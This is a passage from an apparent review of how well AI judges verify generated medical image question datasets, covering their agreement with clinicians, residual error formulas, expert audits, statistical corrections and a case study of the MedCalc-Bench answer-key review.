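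More surprisingly, adding explicit rules for each criterion made the scores of all six judges less accurate. Examples of expert ratings helped most judges with scoring and all six with choosing between texts, but their effect on error detection ranged from a 15-point loss to a 17-point gain. A team that lengthens a verifier's rubric should check whether the longer version works better.

Agreement also varies by criterion. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five judges matched clinicians on 98% of ratings for scientific consensus, but on 68% for missing content and 49% for empathy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

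### Judging from the image

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models as judges without giving them a reference answer. Each model received a medical image, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience had made the same comparisons for 1,026 cases covering 13 parts of the body.

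| Judge | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|
| o1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% |
| Five medical models | 51.3% to 57.8% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Most models agreed with the doctors only about 55% of the time on accuracy, the dimension closest to a verifier's task. The team had deliberately chosen hard cases, keeping questions that at most two of five small models could answer.

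It's unclear how much better a model could have done. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84, but this is always true when three people choose between two options. General practitioners are also not specialists in reading scans or slides, so some of the models' "errors" may have been better choices.

These scores are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 to 2025. Newer judges are better but still need supervision. Even the best judge in JUPE accepted many wrong medical answers. In *BrainTRACE*, specialists found about twice as many critical errors as the judge did.

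### How well current models read medical images

A judge without a reference depends on its own reading of the image. Models now recognise body parts well but are much less reliable at naming diseases:

| Images and task | Model | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT and MRI: choose the body region | GPT-5 | 89% | 25% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 25% |
| CT and MRI: choose the disease | GPT-5 | 41% | 25% |
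| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 25% |
| CT and MRI: name the disease without options | GPT-5 | 16% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | |

These results come from *RadImageNet-VQA*, and both models are from 2025. GPT-5 correctly judged whether a scan was abnormal only 27.5% of the time. Since 28.1% of the scans were normal, it may have called almost every scan normal. The scoring may explain part of this result, because it looked for a plain "yes" or "no" and would have marked a hedged answer wrong. But if GPT-5 does tend to call scans normal, a verifier based on it would tend to reject correct answer keys that name a disease and accept wrong ones that report a normal scan.

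Newer models do better on microscope images. In *CaseScope*, a pathology benchmark from November 2026, four proprietary models chose the right diagnosis from ten options in 57% to 78% of cases. Their scores fell to between 32% and 62% when they had to choose correctly in all ten rotations of the options, so single-pass scores overstate how reliably these models recognise the disease. The best open model fell from 51% to at most 18%.

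Direct comparisons with specialists are scarcer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that developers rarely test medical image models on the exams that certify radiologists. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares models with three human readers on 80 chest X-ray questions. The readers scored 59%, 74% and 81%, and their majority answer scored 76%. Gemma-4-26B, an open model, scored 69% on the 71 questions for which it has a result, which is within the range of the individual readers but below their majority answer. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 45%.

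The closest match with radiologists comes from a test that used written descriptions instead of images. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis in 77% of 60 brain MRI cases, compared with 75% and 83% for two radiologists. A person had already found the abnormalities and described them, which a model must do itself when it has only the scan.

Performance also varies between specialties. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports average diagnostic scores of 0.95 for neurology and 0.93 for ophthalmology, but 0.65 for radiology, the lowest of the eight specialties. The cases combine images with other information, so the high scores aren't evidence that models can read brain scans or eye images that well without that information.

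Sharma and colleagues conclude from difficult patient cases that frontier models stop reading an image after the first finding. A judge that does this could confirm the obvious fracture named in the answer key and miss a second fracture that makes another option correct.

Specialised training may help if there is enough of it. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed general frontier models at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities, and was less easily misled by false clinical assumptions. Neuro-VL is a more promising candidate for checking brain scans than the small medical models in *Med-RewardBench*, although outperforming other models doesn't by itself show that it matches neuroradiologists.

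### Why agreement with a reference does not carry over

The judges in *RadImageNet-VQA* and in the study by Shin and colleagues both reached about 90% agreement, but neither received an image. Shin and colleagues' judge checked answers against written reports, and the *RadImageNet-VQA* judge, Mistral Large, compared them with a reference answer. Without that reference, Mistral Large would have only a question and a proposed answer, with no evidence about the scan. Shin and colleagues recommend that an independent verifier check AI answers before patients see them, but these agreement figures don't show that a verifier would work without a report or reference answer.

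In Jin and colleagues' study, a language model with access to the reference marked answers almost exactly as an expert did, while vision models given only the image accepted most of the wrong answers. The two tasks used different models, but the contrast shows that success at marking against a reference guarantees little about checking an image.

The same gap would appear even if one model did both jobs and never made a mistake in comparing answers. Suppose a judge answers each four-option question from the image and accepts the key only if it matches its own answer. Its accuracy is that of Gemini 2.5 Pro on *RadImageNet-VQA*, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options:

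| Task | Correct keys accepted | Wrong keys accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference, any question | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| From the image, body region | 89% | 4% | 93% |
| From the image, disease | 44% | 19% | 63% |

The judge would still be useful for checking anatomy, but it would reject more than half of the correct disease keys. Assuming that errors are spread evenly is also optimistic, because models tend to make similar mistakes. If the judge's wrong answers always matched the generator's, it would accept 56% of the wrong disease keys and its balanced accuracy would fall to 44%, below chance.

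## How many errors remain after filtering, and how would one know?

The residual error rate, the share of wrong items among those kept, depends on both the generator and the verifier. Let e be the share of generated items that are wrong, a the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts, and t the share of correct items that it accepts. Then

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)t}$$

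Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated items are wrong. On PathVQA, the small models in Jin and colleagues' VeriMap audit accepted 73.8% of wrong answers and 80.7% of correct ones. A verifier with those rates would keep 148 wrong items and 646 correct ones, so 18.6% of the kept items would be wrong. With MirageCheck, the rates were 32.4% and 56.5%, so a verifier would keep 65 wrong items and 452 correct ones. That would lower the share of wrong items among those kept to 12.5%, but it would discard nearly half the dataset.

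For contrast, imagine a verifier whose source text settles the answers, and which accepts 10% of wrong items and 95% of correct ones. It would keep 20 wrong items and 760 correct ones, a residual error rate of 2.6%. The table adds two other starting points:

| Wrong items before filtering | Ordinary verification | MirageCheck | Hypothetical text check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
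| 20% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 6.6% |

The first two verifiers' rates come from models judging their own short answers, so these figures illustrate the formula and don't predict the quality of any dataset.

The formula is simpler when written as the ratio of wrong to correct items:

$$\left(\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}}\right)_{\text{after}} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{a}{t}$$

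Only the ratio between the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong items matters. For ordinary verification it is 0.91, so the filter barely changes the share of wrong items. A stricter verifier helps only if it rejects wrong items disproportionately. To reduce the share of wrong items from 20% to 1%, a verifier must accept correct items at about 25 times the rate of wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of correct items, it can accept no more than about 4% of wrong ones.

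### What expert audits have found

The initial error rate is usually unknown, so the direct way to find the residual rate is to have experts check a sample. Few published audits count wrong keys in the well-known medical VQA datasets. The available reviews of generated questions vary in what the reviewers compared the items with and what they counted as a fault:

- Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, used expert outlines of lesions, cells and other structures to generate 35,480 descriptions, each of which a model must match to the right region of an image.
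- Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBenchAgent*, generated 16,248 breast-imaging questions from existing annotations.
- Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *CliQ-RRG*, trained a system that turns chest X-rays into yes-or-no questions with answers.
- *Expert Knowledge-Aware Image Difference Graph Representation Learning* (2023) introduced questions about the differences between two chest X-rays.
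- Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PathOPEN*, had pathologists rate questions from PathVQA alongside a new set written by pathologists.

| Dataset | Items reviewed | Reviewers | Compared with | Passed a model filter? | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedGround* | From a test set of 10,060 | Three medical annotators per item | Image | Yes | 22% rejected |
| *MedBenchAgent* | 1,000 | Researchers | Annotations | Yes | 0.6% failed |
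| *CliQ-RRG* | 500 | One senior radiologist | Report | None reported | 0.4% hallucinated, 6.2% with lesser faults |
| X-ray differences | 1,700 | Three people | Report | None reported | 2.5% incorrect |
| PathVQA, open-ended | 612 | Five pathologists, one per item | Image | No, only rules | About 18% could not be scored |
| PathVQA, yes-or-no | 50 | Five pathologists, one per item | Image | No, only rules | 34% could not be scored |

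The reviews that included the image found far more faults than those that didn't. The datasets differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the image, but a text-only review can't reveal an error in the text it relies on.

*MedGround* is the clearest case of errors surviving a filter with access to the image. Its items had passed a format check, a set of rules about size and position, and a vision model that judged whether each description was correct and unambiguous. The annotators still rejected 22% by majority vote, mostly because the description fitted more than one object, such as several similar cells in a microscope image. The vision model had received the image with the correct region marked, which makes it easy to confirm that the description fits that region. To detect ambiguity, however, the model also has to search the rest of the image for other regions that fit. The *MedGround*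 team kept the ambiguous items as "natural noise" and called them a small fraction of the dataset, which understates the problem given the 22% rejection rate.

In *MedBenchAgent*, ordinary code derives every answer from the annotations, and a language model writes only the question. All 1,000 sampled answers followed from their annotations, but the reviewers didn't have the images, so they couldn't have noticed a wrong annotation. Six of the sampled items were faulty. Two added unsupported details, and the other four, because of a fault in their template, asked for a BI-RADS category (a standard rating of breast findings) but offered types of finding as options. At that rate, about 65 of the 16,248 questions would have the template fault, and a text search could probably find them.

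The radiologist who reviewed the *CliQ-RRG* pairs found two hallucinations in 500, and Raghaw and colleagues report a "clinical reliability rate" of 99.6%. The pairs counted as reliable include six with a missing finding, two with a timing error, one with the wrong side of the body and one with the wrong severity. Including the hallucinations, 12 pairs (2.4%) have a substantive error.

Even that figure looks low next to the team's automatic evaluation, in which software compared the findings in the generated pairs with those in the original reports. The pairs scored 0.64 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of stated findings that are right with the share of true findings that are stated. Omissions and mistakes by the software may explain part of the gap, but that score is hard to reconcile with so few false pairs.

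The result of an audit also depends on who does it. The three people who checked the questions about X-ray differences found errors in 5% of 500 pairs, 1.1% of 1,000 and 3.5% of 200. If they received random samples, the gap between the first two rates is much too large to be due to chance, so they probably applied different standards. The overall rate of 2.5% is low partly because the most lenient reviewer checked the most pairs.

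The PathVQA results have the same problem. On the yes-or-no questions, the share that a pathologist couldn't score differed by as much as 70 percentage points between reviewers. Each reviewer saw different questions, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the reviewers. The 50 questions were also the first eligible ones in the file rather than a random sample.

Naeem and colleagues told the pathologists to mark an item as impossible to score when they couldn't understand the question or image, or when the material didn't support a judgement. The key to such an item may still be right, but the item is a poor test of a model. Only about 1% of the new open-ended questions written by pathologists got this mark.

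Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the PMC-VQA test questions that had passed two automatic filters, and estimated that over 80% could be kept. The training questions passed the same filters but were not checked by hand. If they are of similar quality, as many as 45,000 of the dataset's 227,000 questions could be unsuitable.

Some expert reviews can't detect a wrong reference answer. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), four medical experts evaluated a model on 108 questions and marked an answer as correct if it matched the reference, so a wrong reference would have gone unnoticed. They could label a question ambiguous, and the team removed the three questions that at least two experts had labelled that way.

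A missing image is easier to catch. *Medmarks* (2026), a review of text-only medical question sets, cites a question about a missing ECG. The physicians' examples show that obvious faults can survive in widely used datasets, but they don't include an overall error rate.

### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

Developers often want a difficult test set, so they keep the questions that strong models get wrong. Like a blind test, this tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

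Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. A strong model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and chooses the wrong key on 10% of the 50. If the developer keeps only the questions the model "missed", 190 sound questions and 45 with wrong keys remain, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 19%. A better model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly would leave only about 48 of them, raising the share to 49%.

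The residual error formula also covers this case, where the filter accepts 90% of wrong items but only 20% of correct ones, like a verifier with its verdicts reversed.

For MedQA-MM, Wang and colleagues' set of hard medical image questions, a panel that included two senior clinicians attributed 29 of 70 wrong answers to problems with the question or data. Models get about 73% of the questions in the finished set wrong. If the same share of those wrong answers came from such problems, roughly 30% of the set's questions would have some problem.

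That estimate is rough, because the 70 answers came from a separate development set and the category covers more than wrong answer keys. But it's high enough that a developer shouldn't assume the model is wrong every time its answer is marked wrong on a hard test set.

A developer can reduce the number of remaining errors by having clinicians check every question that all the strong models miss, starting with those where the models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. A clinician should decide which answer is right, because the models may share a mistake.

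### How many items to check

A clean audit doesn't prove that a dataset has no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no errors is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of items are wrong therefore takes about 300 items with no errors. If the sample contains one error, it takes about 470 items, and with two errors about 630. An audit of 15 accepted items, as in MedVLSynther, can't show at this confidence level that the error rate is below 18%, even if all 15 are sound.

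One person could check three hundred items in six to eight hours at the pace of the reviewers in *3D-RAD*, who had the clinical reports.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If reviewers miss one error in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. Having at least two clinicians review each item independently catches some of the errors that one reviewer would miss and also shows where their standards differ.

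A sample that is large enough overall can be too small for a particular kind of image. Images of bacteria make up 1.2% of the *MedGround* test set, so a random sample of 300 would include about four. Even if all four were sound, more than half of the bacteria items could be faulty. Ambiguous descriptions were most common in bacteria and cell images, so the overall rate understates the problem where it is worst. An auditor can instead draw a fixed number of items from each imaging method, then weight the results by each method's share of the dataset. To claim an error rate below 1% for every method separately, the auditor would need about 300 items from each, all without faults.

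The auditor should sample rejected items as well as kept ones. Suppose a verifier keeps 7,800 of 10,000 items and rejects 2,200. Clinicians check 300 from each group and find 8 wrong items among those kept and 245 among those rejected. Scaled to the full groups, that is about 208 wrong items kept and 1,797 rejected. The generator made errors in about 20% of all items, and the verifier accepted about 10% of the wrong ones. An audit of the kept items alone couldn't have shown either rate, or that the verifier discarded about 400 sound items.

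Reviewers should see the two groups mixed together, without the verdicts. The scoring also has to keep good wording from making up for a wrong answer. In *MediConfusion* (2024), a radiologist rated every generated question from 1 to 10, and any incorrect question got a 1. The team kept a pair of questions only if both scored at least 5.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge model can check a whole dataset, but the share of items it flags as wrong isn't the error rate. It misses some wrong items and flags some correct ones. If s is the share of wrong items that the judge flags and r is the share of correct items that it flags, then the overall flagged share f is

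$$f = es + (1-e)r$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{f - r}{s - r}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. The developer first measures s and r on a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled.

The correction works well with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The next table compares a judge that has those error rates to one that has the average rates from JUPE's medical questions, 36.5% and 24.8%. Both check 1,000 items, 20% of them wrong, and the developer has measured each judge's error rates on 100 wrong and 100 correct items.

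| | Accurate judge | JUPE average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items flagged (s) | 87.1% | 36.5% |
| Correct items flagged (r) | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| Expected share flagged (f) | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| Estimated error rate if it flags one percentage point more | 21.2% | 28.5% |
| Approximate 95% margin of error | ±5 points | More than ±60 points |

With the JUPE rates, the denominator is only 0.117, so the formula multiplies any error in f by more than eight. If the judge flagged 24% of the items, the estimated error rate would be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable when the denominator is small.

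Most of the uncertainty comes from r, because 80% of the items are correct, so a small error in their flagging rate affects the total more than the same error in the rate for wrong items. Labelling more correct items would therefore help more than labelling more wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a method for dividing the calibration set between the two groups to reduce the margin of error. For developers who have only rough limits on a judge's error rates, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses those limits directly.

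A larger calibration set doesn't help if its errors are unlike those in the dataset. JUPE's judges caught 84% of planted errors but only 42.4% of natural ones. Suppose a developer measures s, the share of errors the judge catches, on planted errors, but the dataset's errors are natural. If 20% of the dataset is wrong and the judge flags 23.3% of correct items, as on JUPE's main set, the corrected estimate of the error rate would be about 6%.

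The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, points out that a reported error rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the cases. The same problem applies to a filtered dataset, because the verifier has already removed everything it flagged. If it gives the same verdicts on a second run, it will flag nothing, however many errors remain.

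### How much expert work can a judge save?

A developer can also combine a small expert audit with a judge's verdicts on the full dataset. One such method, PPI++, starts with the error rate the experts found in their sample. It then adjusts this rate if the judge flags a different share of the full dataset than of the sample. Suppose the experts find that 4% of their sample is wrong, while the judge flags 10% of the sample and 12% of the full dataset. If the method gives the judge a weight of one half, the estimate rises by half the two-point difference, to 5%.

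The weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. In the best case, where the judge has checked a very large dataset and the weight is ideal, the share of expert labels saved is

$$\rho^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true state of the items. Applied to the two judges above, this gives:

| Wrong items in the dataset | Accurate judge | JUPE average |
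|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% saved | 1% saved |
| 2.6% | 35% saved | 0.2% saved |

When 20% of items are wrong, 300 expert labels combined with the accurate judge are as informative as 1,000 labels without a judge. The developer would still need 990 labels with the average JUPE judge. A judge also saves fewer labels after a good filter, because most of the items that even an accurate judge flags are then false alarms.

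Model judges can't yet replace much of the expert work in estimating error rates for medical image questions that can't be settled from text. In *PathOPEN*, two vision models rated how close wrong answers were to the correct one, and their average agreement with the pathologists was barely above chance (kappas of 0.11 and 0.14).

### The MedCalc-Bench review

Judges can still help by choosing which items experts should check. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used them this way on MedCalc-Bench, an image-free benchmark that tests whether a model can calculate medical scores, such as the risk of readmission, from a written patient description. GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from each description, and short programs had calculated the reference answers from them.

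The team reviewed the 1,047 test questions in three phases:

1. **Audit:** Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each reference answer and how the benchmark had derived it, with access to web search. It did this five times per question and flagged 279 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs. A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with all seven flags.
2. **Recalculation:** The same model calculated each answer again, five times, without seeing the original. Its runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. For 286 questions, or 27.3% of the full test set, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5% or stated that the question had no answer.
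3. **Physician review:** Three physicians worked out answers to 50 of the 286 disputed questions, with one physician per question. In most cases they saw neither the old answer nor the new one. The new answers matched theirs in 37 cases (74%) and the originals in 10 (20%).

Some of the original errors were plain mistakes. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case, and one program counted the same feature twice when it calculated a coma score. Other questions had no single right answer. For example, a description might cover several weeks with no indication of which date to use for the score.

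Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the reference answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The physicians' results don't support "at least", because the physicians agreed with the original answer in a fifth of the disputed cases they reviewed. If that share held for all 286 disputed questions, about 229 of the original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true number could be lower, because the team favoured the questions with the largest disagreements when choosing which ones the physicians would review.

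But the other 761 questions probably contain errors too. For 160 of them, the model's runs didn't agree on an answer, and for the remaining 601, its answer roughly matched the original. The physicians reviewed none of the 761 in the third phase. Reviewing a random sample from both groups would have let them estimate how many errors the model missed. The similar results of the first two phases are weak evidence that the total is right, since one model did both and could have repeated its mistakes. An earlier team, whose work Ye and colleagues cite, had recommended removing only 10.3% of the questions after a clinician's review.

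Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the revised ones. Some of that rise may come from models agreeing with one another, since Gemini had produced most of the revised answers using the same kinds of tools as the tested models. But the physicians' review of a sample suggests that much of the rise is real.

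To measure the effect on training, the team also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original answers and one with the recalculated ones. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%. The original answers still improved the model's score despite their errors, perhaps because most of them were right.

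The 13.5-point gap overstates the benefit for typical questions, because the 50 questions came from those on which the two sets of answers disagreed. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 test questions, marked against the revised answers, and about 1 point on related medical tests. The experiment used only one small model, but the comparison is more direct than the one in MedVLSynther because both copies trained on the same questions, and the reference answers were the only intended difference.

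A similar review of image questions would be harder, because in the original review Gemini usually had the facts in the written description and could look up the formula.

Corrections don't always reach the people who use a dataset. The MedCalc-Bench team began releasing revised versions in November 2025. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, they came much closer with the original version than with a revised one.
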